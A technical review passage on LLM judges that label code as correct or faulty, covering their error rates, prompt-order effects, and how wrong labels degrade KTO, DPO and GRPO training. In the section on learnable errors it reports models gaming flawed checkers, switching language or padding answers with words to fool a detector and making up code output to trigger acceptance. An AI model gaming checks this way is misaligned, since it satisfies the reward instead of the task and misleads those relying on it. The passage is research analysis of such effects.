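Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so if the model writes its verdict first, the reasoning that follows can support or contradict the verdict but can't change it.

In 15 responses from Mahmud's main experiment, the judge gave a verdict and then a reason that reached the opposite conclusion. For example, GPT-4.1 mini rejected a correct module and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." When Mahmud asked for the reason first, the judges got all 15 of these cases right.

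That prompt also told judges to trace the module's signals and timing step by step. To separate the effect of order from the effect of this instruction, Mahmud tested all four combinations on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The averages for the three judges were:

| Prompt | False rejection | False acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict, then short reason | 50.3% | 2.6% | 73.5% |
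| verdict, then step-by-step trace | 51.5% | 2.9% | 72.2% |
| short reason, then verdict | 28.1% | 8.8% | 81.4% |
| step-by-step trace, then verdict | 17.8% | 8.8% | 86.7% |

Moving a short reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 9.6 points while its typical answer grew only from 100 to 105 tokens. Tracing before the verdict worked best, while tracing after it roughly tripled the length of the answers and had no benefit.

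Part of the change was a shift towards leniency. When the judges gave a short reason first, the three together made 76 fewer false rejections but 21 more false acceptances. All the extra false acceptances came from the two GPT-4.1 models. Gemma accepted slightly fewer faulty modules and rejected fewer correct ones, so it became better at telling correct modules from faulty ones.

Mahmud chose these three judges because, of the twelve, they had improved most when the prompt changed both the order and the instruction, so the average effect on other judges is smaller. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. For GPT-5.4, the larger version of the STEP-KTODER judge, the combined change lowered false rejection from 28.9% to 19.3% and left false acceptance at 3.5%. Its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant after Mahmud corrected for the number of models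 tested.

Nechnech and colleagues also required their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, to give its label before a one-sentence reason, with no other text. Unless the model reasoned in hidden tokens first, it had to predict the results of about five tests before writing out any reasoning. Its high false-rejection rate may therefore reflect the answer format as much as its ability to trace code.

Having a judge reason before it scores code doesn't always help much. Crupi and colleagues compared two GPT-4-turbo prompts, one for a bare score and one for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, the model's agreement with the test results, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose only from 0.16 to 0.21 for Java and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Python. Another prompt that encouraged slow reasoning gave 0.15 for Java and 0.11 for Python. Many of the tasks lacked information that reasoning can't supply.

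### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen's judges became stricter when they had to explain and fix the code. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the order of the answer can't explain the change. But a model reads the whole prompt before it writes, so a request for a fix can affect the verdict even though the fix comes later.

The longest prompt requires further work only after a "no" answer, which may imply that the code probably has a fault. Jin and Chen see the effect as a shift towards fault-finding, in which the model searches harder for problems and reports ones that don't exist.

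For GPT-4o, however, most of the change came earlier. Its false-rejection rate on correct HumanEval programs was:

- 26.2% when it gave only a verdict
- 58.5% when it also gave a short explanation
- 73.2% when it had to explain a rejection and fix the code

The middle prompt asked why the code did or did not meet the requirement, so it didn't hint at a fault. One possible reason for the increase is that a rejection is easier to justify, because it takes only one alleged fault, whereas a convincing case for a pass has to cover every permitted input. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar jump with the middle prompt, from 57.3% to 86.6%, and no further increase with the longest prompt. Asking for an explanation had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rejected more correct programs only when it also had to provide a fix.

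GPT-4o's explanations didn't always support its stricter verdicts. Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which the two contradicted each other, and in 93% of them GPT-4o had rejected a program it described as correct. In 88% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 147 contradictions, it had accepted a program while describing a fault. A verdict given too early can therefore be wrong in either direction. The exact counts are uncertain because GPT-4o identified the contradictions, including its own.

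The STEP-KTODER prompt told the model to act as a code reviewer, though it didn't ask for a fix. Mahmud's prompts warned judges not to assume that valid syntax means correct behaviour. Either instruction might encourage rejections, but neither study tested its prompt without the instruction, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Irrelevant cues

Text that carries no information about correctness can also change a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to coding tasks, one correct and one wrong, and asked which was better. They then kept the answers the same and added notes about them to the prompt. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft.

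For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of code-generation pairs judged correctly was:

| Note about the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| confident in tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| long and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

Calling an answer refined or confident made the judge favour it, whether or not it was correct. Calling it long and detailed had the opposite effect. These effects were often strongest on difficult tasks. On hard code-repair pairs, calling the correct answer refined raised the judge's accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6%, while calling the wrong answer refined lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7%. The judge may rely more on other cues when it can't tell from the code which answer is right.

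Some of these shifts may be due to missing verdicts. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so the notes may have changed which pairs counted as well as which answers it chose. But notes also affected the judge from OpenAI's GPT series, whose accuracy on pairs of unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia.

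These judges had to choose one of two answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a cue makes a judge reject a correct program. A training pipeline would also normally use the same prompt for every candidate, so the cues that vary would be in the code itself, such as its comments, variable names and layout.

Changes to the code's form do affect pass or fail verdicts. The harmless rewrites by Crupi and colleagues made GPT-3.5-turbo reject 46% of the Java functions and 54% of the Python functions that it had previously accepted, considerably more than GPT-4-turbo did. Crupi and colleagues also suggest that judges underrate human-written code because it looks less natural to them than code from a language model. If so, judges might rate the model's own candidates more favourably than the reference solutions, but the other causes of false rejection would still apply.

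### Why asking again doesn't help

If false rejections were random errors, developers could reduce them by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Mahmud tested this by collecting five answers per module from each of three judges, using a setting that lets answers vary between runs.

| Judge | Five correct votes | Five wrong votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 |
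| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 |

Each judge gave five identical votes on 93% or 94% of the 228 modules. Majority voting never improved accuracy over a single answer and lowered it by at most 1.3 percentage points.

GPT-5.4's errors on the same module were far from independent. Its single answers were right 84% of the time on average. If each answer had independently had an 84% chance of being right, the majority of five would have been right about 97% of the time, and all five would have agreed on only about 42% of modules. The majority was actually right 83.3% of the time, and on 28 of the 38 modules where it was wrong, all five answers were wrong.

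This would be expected if the judge misapplies the same language rule or adds the same requirement each time it reads a module. It is also compatible with the illustration of 5.5 tests, where 11% is the share of tests that the judge gets wrong, since it may well get the same ones wrong on every run. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still reject a large share of correct code.

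## How wrong labels change the training signal

The harm from a judge's errors depends on how many correct functions the training data contains and on how the loss turns a label into an update. The calculations below are illustrations and don't come from the cited papers. They combine the measured error rates of the STEP-KTODER judge with the formulas for KTO and DPO. A function counts as "correct" if it passes its tests when run.

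### Most of the fail labels are wrong

At the ratio that Nechnech and colleagues report for their training data, about 2.5 passing functions for each failing one, 350 functions would include 250 correct and 100 faulty ones. A judge that rejects 47.8% of correct functions and accepts 5.9% of faulty ones would label them as follows:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 120 | 250 |
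| Faulty | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| All | 136 | 214 | 350 |

The judge labels 61% of these functions as failing, although only 29% fail, and only 44% of its fail labels are correct. Its pass labels are 96% correct, but it labels too few functions as passing.

The high share of correct functions makes the fail labels less reliable. If half the functions were faulty, 66% of the same judge's fail labels would be right. Even Farrag's newer judges, which are much better, would give some wrong fail labels with 2.5 correct programs for each faulty one. 79% of their fail labels would be right given their error rates on the audited labels, or 91% given their error rates based on adjudicated labels.

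The judge's errors also create false conflicts between step labels and outcome labels. If a working program has three correct functions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge rejects at least one function is $1 - 0.522^3$, or 86%. The judge would keep most of the 1,397 real conflicts in the training data, but the reference solutions alone could add more than 3,000 false ones, which the loss would treat the same way as real ones.

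These figures depend on the assumption that the judge's error rates on sampled candidates also apply to the training set. Probably more than half of the correct functions in that set come from the reference solutions, which a larger model rewrote. Nechnech and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejected these rewritten solutions.

### What a false rejection does under KTO

For each function, KTO's loss depends on $u = \beta(r - z_0)$, where $r$ is the log-ratio and $z_0$ the reference point. With all weights at 1, the loss is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a pass label and $1-\sigma(-u)$ for a fail label. Since $\sigma(-u) = 1-\sigma(u)$, the slopes of the two losses with respect to $r$ are

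$$\text{pass: } -\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{fail: } +\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

A flipped label therefore reverses the update without changing its size, provided that both labels share one reference point, as in STEP-KTODER, and that point stays fixed during the update.

Let +1 be the upward push that a correct function gets from a right label, and −1 the downward push on a faulty one. With judge labels, the average pushes become

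$$\text{correct: } (1-0.478) - 0.478 = 1 - 2(0.478) = +0.044$$

$$\text{faulty: } -\big(1 - 2(0.059)\big) = -0.882$$

The judge's errors cancel nearly all of the upward push on correct functions but leave most of the downward push on faulty ones. The average push over the whole training mix changes from +0.43 to −0.22.

Both results equal 0.463 times the true push, minus 0.419. The errors therefore cut the contrast between correct and faulty code by slightly more than half and add a constant downward push to both. The reference point doesn't remove that constant, because it affects how strongly KTO pushes a function, while only the label determines the direction.

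A constant push would have no effect if training covered every possible program in proportion to its probability, because probabilities must add up to 1. But the training set has only a few programs per task, so pushing all of them down moves probability to programs outside the set, which the labels contain no information about. A fail label on a correct function is especially unhelpful, because it makes the model less likely to write that function again without indicating what to write instead.

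In the STEP-KTODER experiment, the outcome labels still came from tests, which limits the damage because the outcome loss continued to push up programs that worked as a whole. However, the step labels became less able to protect correct functions inside failing programs. In the earlier example of a failing program that shares three correct functions with its reference solution, judge labels would reduce the average net push on those functions from 0.0125 to about 0.0006.

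There is some evidence that penalising undesirable examples too heavily can do harm even when the labels come from execution. Nechnech and colleagues raised the weight of these examples from 1 to 2.5. In the step loss, this lowered no benchmark score by more than 0.6 percentage points. In the outcome loss, it cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, from 12.7% to 4.9%. They suggest that the higher weight made the model learn to avoid failures at the expense of reinforcing what worked. Each setting appears to be a single training run, but the drop is large. The step-loss result is more relevant to judge labels, and it suggests that penalising faulty functions more heavily does little harm by itself, though penalising correct functions may be worse.

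### Errors tied to particular kinds of code

The average push of +0.044 would describe training well only if the judge's errors were random. Even then, the model would learn slowly from correct functions. Among 100 similar correct functions, the judge would accept about 52 and reject 48, a net push of about 4, but chance alone would typically move that figure by 10 in either direction. It would take about 2,000 similar functions for the net push to be twice the chance variation.

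If the judge's errors depend on the code, training can push different kinds of correct function in opposite directions, which the average error rate doesn't show. With unit weights, KTO pushes a kind of function up if the judge accepts it more than half the time and down otherwise. Suppose half of the correct functions call another function, which the judge can't see. If the judge rejects 76% of these and 20% of the rest, the overall false-rejection rate is 48%, almost exactly the measured rate. The average push is then −0.52 on functions that call others and +0.60 on those that don't. More data would make this pattern easier to learn, and the model could learn to avoid helper functions altogether.

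The split in this example is invented, but some unevenness is very likely. Mahmud's judges almost always repeated their verdict on the same hardware module, so their errors depended on the code. In the example of the failing program and its reference solution, the shared functions have the same text and tests in both. A consistent judge would give both copies the same label, so each shared function would almost always get a net push of +0.0125 or −0.0125 rather than an amount near the average.

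A false-rejection rate of 47.8% is so close to one half that even moderate differences between kinds of code would put the rate above one half for some of them, reversing the training signal. If a judge rejects 10% of correct functions overall, its rate could vary much more before the signal reversed for any common kind of code.

### Why pairs change the arithmetic

DPO always pushes one program up and another down. To see how the same judge would affect it, suppose that half of the available programs are correct, and that the judge's error rates for functions also apply to whole programs. Each pair consists of a random program that the judge passed and a random one that it failed. Of the programs it passes, 90% are correct, and of those it fails, 34% are correct. This gives the following pairs, with the shares for a 2.5-to-1 mix alongside:

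| Preferred program | Dispreferred program | Balanced pool | 2.5-to-1 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | faulty | 60% | 42% |
| faulty | correct | 3% | 2% |
| correct | correct | 30% | 54% |
| faulty | faulty | 7% | 2% |

Reversed pairs are rare because the judge must both reject a correct program and accept an incorrect one, and this judge seldom accepts incorrect programs. In the balanced pool, 37% of pairs compare two programs of equal correctness. Each of these pairs trains the model to prefer one program over an equally good one, but if the judge's errors are random, these effects mostly cancel out across pairs.

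Correct programs are preferred in 90% of the balanced pairs and dispreferred in 34%, so their net upward push is 0.56, compared with 1 for perfect labels. Faulty programs get an equal downward push.

| Push remaining with judge labels, balanced pool | Correct programs | Faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 4% | 88% |
| DPO | 56% | 56% |

On this reasoning, a strict judge may harm KTO more than DPO. The constant downward push can't arise in DPO, because every pair pushes one response up and the other down equally hard.

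There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Given ten correct and ten faulty candidates, a strict judge passes only about six, which leaves DPO with about six separate pairs instead of ten. DPO also gives heavy weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Mislabelled pairs often fall into this group, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, so the model can overfit to them. KTO pushes less on examples far from the reference point, which gives some protection against those that contradict everything else the model has learned.

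Wang and colleagues also show how reversed pairs limit what DPO can learn. If a share $\eta$ of pairs is reversed at random, the best possible gap between the two log-ratios is

$$r_w - r_l = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

If no pairs were reversed, the gap could grow without limit. In the balanced pool, about 5% of the pairs that differ in correctness are reversed, which limits the gap to about 29 when $\beta = 0.1$. A short training run would normally stay far below that limit. Reversed pairs would therefore be a minor problem with this judge, and the many uninformative pairs would be a bigger one.

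Those uninformative pairs are harmless only if the judge chooses between the two programs in each pair at random. If it consistently passes correct programs in one style and fails correct programs in another, DPO will learn to prefer the first style. Nechnech and colleagues didn't use DPO to train on judge labels, so the comparison between the two methods is untested.

### Experiments with noisy pairs

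An influential early experiment on wrong preference labels found that only their number mattered. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to continue dialogues. A larger model scored the answers, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They then reversed some preferences in one of three ways:

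- at random
- more often when two answers had similar scores
- by adding random errors to the scores

They trained with DPO and measured how often the trained model beat the original. The three types of noise did similar damage at the same noise rate. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of reversed pairs lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but did worse than the original at 50%.

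For a rough comparison with the strict judge, we can count each pair of equal correctness as half wrong. The noise rate is then 22% in the balanced pool and 30% in the 2.5-to-1 pool. Both are below the noise rates at which Gao and colleagues saw the steepest losses.

None of the three noise types in the experiment favoured a particular kind of answer, such as longer summaries. The finding that noise type doesn't matter is therefore weak evidence about judges that repeatedly misread the same code. The experiment also used only preference pairs, so it didn't test the constant push that arises in KTO.

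*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why unequal error rates are less of a problem for pairs. It considers labels whose error rate depends on whether the first or second answer is better. The order of the two answers is arbitrary, and swapping them turns one kind of error into the other, so the expected loss is the same as with a single error rate for both orders. In one example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs. The labels are always right for those pairs but wrong for half of the rest, which is equivalent to reversing 10% of all labels at random.

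With single labels, an error can't swap a correct function with a faulty one, so the difference between the two error rates affects KTO in full. The result for pairs also assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the content of the answers, which is doubtful for code judges.

Nishimori and colleagues also recommend losses whose values under the right and wrong labels add up to a constant. KTO with unit weights has this property, since $1-\sigma(u)$ and $1-\sigma(-u)$ add up to 1. With equal error rates below one half, it would learn in the right direction, but more slowly. The STEP-KTODER judge's error rates are far from equal.

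### False rejection and false acceptance in reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied the two errors separately mainly in reinforcement learning. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, it removes any constant push, as pairing does in DPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average difference in training weight between correct and faulty answers is then $J/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards and

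$$J = 1 - \text{false-rejection rate} - \text{false-acceptance rate}$$

The model learns in the right direction when $J$ is positive, has no consistent direction when $J$ is zero, and learns in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative. The STEP-KTODER judge has a $J$ of 0.463, which is also the fraction of the contrast that remained under KTO.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the results of the tests. Each score is an average over five runs on 594 other problems:

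| False rejection | False acceptance | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model solved about 12.8% of problems before training, so rewards that rejected 70% of correct programs still gave 40% of the gain from perfect rewards. Under unit-weight KTO, the same false-rejection rate would push correct programs down by 0.4 on average, so the training algorithm can matter as much as the judge.

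At the same $J$, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous. But their formula suggests that this depends on how often the model succeeds. When most attempts fail, as they did here, false rejections make nearly all rewards zero. The rewards then have a small standard deviation, so GRPO gives the few remaining passes a large weight. At the model's starting accuracy, the formula predicts an initial signal 2.3 times as strong with false rejections alone as with false acceptances alone. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, the signal is only about 25% stronger, because many groups contain no pass.

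When most attempts succeed, false rejections weaken the signal more than false acceptances do. With 2.5 correct answers for each faulty one, the signal in the formula is about 1.5 times as strong with false acceptances alone as with false rejections alone. So the finding that false rejections are less harmful may not apply to easy tasks, which make up most of the STEP-KTODER data. It may also not hold over long training runs, because Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the share of faulty answers eventually shrinks faster when there are no false rejections.

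Their theory also predicts that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as $J$ is positive. Slower learning still matters when the amount of training is fixed, and the models trained with noise were still behind after two passes through the data. The prediction fails when training includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, because the model then settles at a point that depends on $J$. DPO and KTO both compare the model with a frozen copy, and STEP-KTODER passes through its data only once, so weaker labels would probably worsen the final result as well as slow learning.

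### Judges as the source of reward

Random flips only roughly imitate a judge's errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the experiment closest to the STEP-KTODER judge. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems and replaced test execution with a judge that read the code and its tests and predicted each test's result. The reward was the share of tests the judge expected to pass, so one false alarm removed only part of the reward. They then evaluated the trained model by running the real tests on 90 other problems.

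| Source of reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 0.487 | |
| running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The model trained with the larger judge came close to the result from real tests. With the smaller judge, the model peaked early and then got worse, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passes, so they made few false rejections. The smaller judge's pass labels were wrong more often, which points to false acceptance as the problem. But each judge was used in only one training run, and each assessed the output of a different trained model, so Plesner and colleagues can't say which property of the judges caused the gap.

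They also varied the two error rates separately, but this can't show which error is worse. Within each group, their method flipped either all the passes or none, and either all the failures or none. If it flipped only the passes or only the failures, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates therefore did not change the training signal.

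How errors were distributed within a group seemed to matter. With 10% noise, reversing the results for whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, but reversing them for individual programs gave 0.864. Reversing a whole group sends one update in the wrong direction but leaves the ranking correct in most groups. Reversing individual programs damages the ranking in many groups, and a judge's errors are closer to this pattern.

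### When the model can learn the errors

A judge's mistakes become more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems by building specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. False rejections mostly slowed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched to another format. When it rejected every correct answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to add repeated English words that fooled the language detector. If the checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of problem, the model can't avoid the error and learns nothing about that kind of problem.

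False acceptances had more serious effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy stalled at 64.3% with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". With a perfect checker, accuracy was 85.6%. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but "python" led it to write code and make up the output.

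The number of errors at the start didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, and the model stopped improving early. When the checker accepted errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the model did worse.

Weak tests don't necessarily produce errors of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the false acceptances that MBPP's own tests produce, which recur on the same tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that these false acceptances raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and didn't increase over 800 updates. But the weak repository tests that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied held their model back by several points, so the result for short Python problems doesn't carry over to larger projects.

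False rejections by real checkers also measurably harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of mathematics problems in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, mostly because the checker couldn't handle differences in language, format or notation. Repairing such errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. By the calculation above, about 56% of the STEP-KTODER judge's fail labels are wrong, a higher share than in that study.

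Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that the most harmful errors are false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Their conclusion applies less directly to STEP-KTODER, which labels a fixed set of programs before training starts. The model can't search for code that the judge wrongly accepts, so the collapse seen with "python" is unlikely. But it also can't try other ways of writing a correct function until the judge accepts one, which is how the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments recovered from false rejections.

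## What happened when judge labels replaced test labels

Nechnech and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct with step labels from GPT-5.4 mini instead of execution labels, to find out whether a judge could replace the function tests. They kept the programs, outcome labels and training settings the same. On the hardest benchmark, the resulting model solved fewer problems than a model trained without step labels, and slightly fewer than it had before any of this training.

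The judge replaced test execution in only part of this method. Tests still supplied the outcome labels and had already guided the choice of training programs. The judge's input also included each function's tests, so it labelled only functions that had tests.

### Scores on seven benchmarks

Each score below is the share of problems the model solved in one attempt. BigCodeBench is a set of tasks that use many different software libraries, and BigCodeBench Hard is a subset of the more difficult ones.

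| Benchmark | Before training | KTO, no step labels | Execution step labels | Judge step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.860 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.817 |
| MBPP | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| MBPP+ | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.354 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.112 |

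Nechnech and colleagues report that replacing execution labels with judge labels lowered scores on the two hardest benchmarks, by 25.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.8% on LiveCodeBench. These losses amount to only five and four problems if BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems and this release of LiveCodeBench has 268. With those totals, nearly all the scores correspond to whole numbers of problems. On that basis, the model trained with judge labels solved 14 problems on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 19 with execution labels, 17 with KTO and 15 before training. On LiveCodeBench it solved 30, compared with 34, 31 and 27 respectively.

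The largest loss by number of problems was on the full BigCodeBench, about 15 of 1,140. The Hard tasks are part of that set, so about ten of the 15 must be easier tasks. On HumanEval, using judge labels eliminated the whole gain from training. The MBPP score didn't change, and on MBPP+ the judge-trained model solved about two more problems.

### How much step labels helped in the first place

The judge could remove only the gain from step labels, unless it also did further damage. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the two hardest benchmarks, using the same benchmark sizes. Target-DPO, a rival method, takes pairs of programs from debugging sessions and concentrates the DPO loss on the tokens that changed.

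| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | Target-DPO | KTO | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 14 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 15 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, LiveCodeBench | 27 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 16 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
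| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 34 | 34 | 30 | 34 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 20 | 22 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LiveCodeBench | 36 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 38 |

STEP-KTODER beat KTO in all eight rows, but in six of them by a single problem. For the smallest model, the reported improvement of 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard is a rise from 9 problems solved to 10. The consistent gains are some evidence that step labels help, though the rows aren't independent, because the models were trained on largely the same tasks and function tests. The label swap used the 3-billion-parameter model, which had gained the most from execution step labels, so replacing them could erase a larger gain than in the other models.

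### Could the loss be chance?

Nechnech and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times with KTO and three times with execution step labels, changing only the random seed. The table gives averages and standard deviations for these runs. They report only one run with judge labels.

| Benchmark | KTO, three runs | Execution labels, three runs | Judge labels, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
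| HumanEval | 0.872 ± 0.006 | 0.872 ± 0.006 | 0.860 |
| MBPP+ | 0.628 ± 0.003 | 0.628 ± 0.003 | 0.635 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.364 ± 0.004 | 0.365 ± 0.003 | 0.354 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 0.113 ± 0.004 | 0.128 ± 0.000 | 0.095 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.109 ± 0.006 | 0.123 ± 0.006 | 0.112 |

On BigCodeBench Hard, the judge-trained model scored well below both averages. The gap is three to five problems, while a standard deviation of 0.004 is less than one problem, so the training seed alone is unlikely to explain it. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is much weaker. The judge-trained model scored slightly above the KTO average there, so the result shows at most that judge labels removed the benefit of step labels, not that they were worse than having none.

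Repeated seeds don't show how much a result depends on the particular problems in the benchmark. Suppose the judge-trained model failed five of the Hard problems that the other model solved, and solved none that the other failed. If the label source made no difference, the chance that all five would favour the same model is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. The evidence would be weaker if the judge-trained model also solved some problems that the other failed. The loss on the full BigCodeBench makes a real effect more likely. Judge labels probably did harm the model, but one run isn't enough to determine by how much.

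### What the other training runs suggest about the cause

Nechnech and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method changed. All of these runs except the last used execution labels.

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 19 | 34 |
| step loss at half or double weight | 18 | 34 |
| failing functions weighted 2.5 times | 18 | 34 |
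| failing programs weighted 2.5 times | 18 | 13 |
| conflicting step labels masked | 17 | 32 |
| no step loss (KTO) | 17 | 31 |
| step loss also used with one labelled function | 17 | 31 |
| step loss only | 15 | 30 |
| full method with judge labels | 14 | 30 |

Masking the conflicts between step labels and outcome labels removed most of the benefit of step labels. The judge would have kept most of the real conflicts, yet its labels did worse than masking, so the harm came from something the judge added. This was probably its false rejections, which create thousands of new conflicts by marking correct functions in working programs as failing.

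If so, Nechnech and colleagues tested the judge under one of the least favourable settings. They kept conflicts because this helped with execution labels, where a conflict often exposes a hidden fault. With a strict judge, most conflicts are mistakes. Masking them would have left few false rejections in passing programs, and the model would probably have scored close to KTO instead of below it. A smaller weight on the step loss would also have limited the damage, since a weight of zero is the same as KTO.

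The step-only run, with correct step labels and no outcome loss, scored about the same as the judge run, which had a correct outcome loss but many wrong step labels. So the outcome labels did not make up for the judge's errors. This fits the earlier calculation that, with false rejections, training barely raises the probability of correct functions.

Using a strict judge's labels adds downward pushes overall and applies many of them to correct functions. The run that weighted failing functions 2.5 times only increased the overall downward push. By the earlier arithmetic, it shifted the average push about two thirds as far as the judge did, yet the number of problems solved fell by only one. The downward pushes on correct functions therefore seem to matter more than the overall increase.

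These comparisons are all fairly rough, because each changed setting appears to be a single run and differences of one or two problems could easily be noise. For example, applying the step loss to programs with only one labelled function removed the entire gain over KTO, although in many of those programs the step loss does little more than repeat the outcome loss. Either the method is sensitive to small changes or its benefit is hard to measure with so few solved problems.

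### Comparisons that are missing

The most useful missing experiment is to flip 47.8% of the passing step labels and 5.9% of the failing ones at random, then train a model on the result. If that model did as badly as the judge-trained one, the error rates would explain the harm. If it did better, the cause would be the kinds of code that the judge tends to reject. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* draws a similar distinction for tests. A test that wrongly accepts a program does so every time, so the error doesn't average out as random flips do.

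Plesner and colleagues did run random controls next to their judges, in the reinforcement learning experiment on MBPP described earlier. The best scores during training were:

| Source of reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| tests, no errors | 0.900 |
| judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| tests, results reversed for 10% of programs | 0.864 |
| tests, 10% of single test results reversed | 0.854 |
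| tests, results reversed for 40% of groups | 0.817 |
| judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |
| tests, results reversed for 50% of groups | 0.599 |

The larger judge did about as much harm as random label errors on 10% of programs. The smaller judge did more harm than reversing 40% of all groups. These comparisons give a useful but imprecise measure of a judge's effect on training, because Plesner and colleagues redrew the random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

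Nechnech and colleagues also did not repeat the run with a better judge, so their result applies to one model with one prompt. A newer model, or a prompt that asks for the reason before the label, might have made fewer false rejections.

The experiments did not include DPO training on judge labels, so they don't show whether the loss comes from the judge alone or from the combination of a strict judge and KTO.

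### Are execution labels necessary?

Nechnech and colleagues conclude that execution labels are essential within their framework's operating regime. This is right in practice, because the judge needed the function tests in its prompt, and running a few small tests on a short function takes very little time. Someone who already has those tests gains almost nothing by asking a model to predict the results.

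The experiment shows that one judge's labels were worse than no step labels on one benchmark, and probably on a second, but not that every judge's labels would be. The larger judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, because it came close to real tests without any special training. Like GPT-5.4 mini, it saw the tests, but it gave a verdict on each one instead of a single verdict on the whole function.

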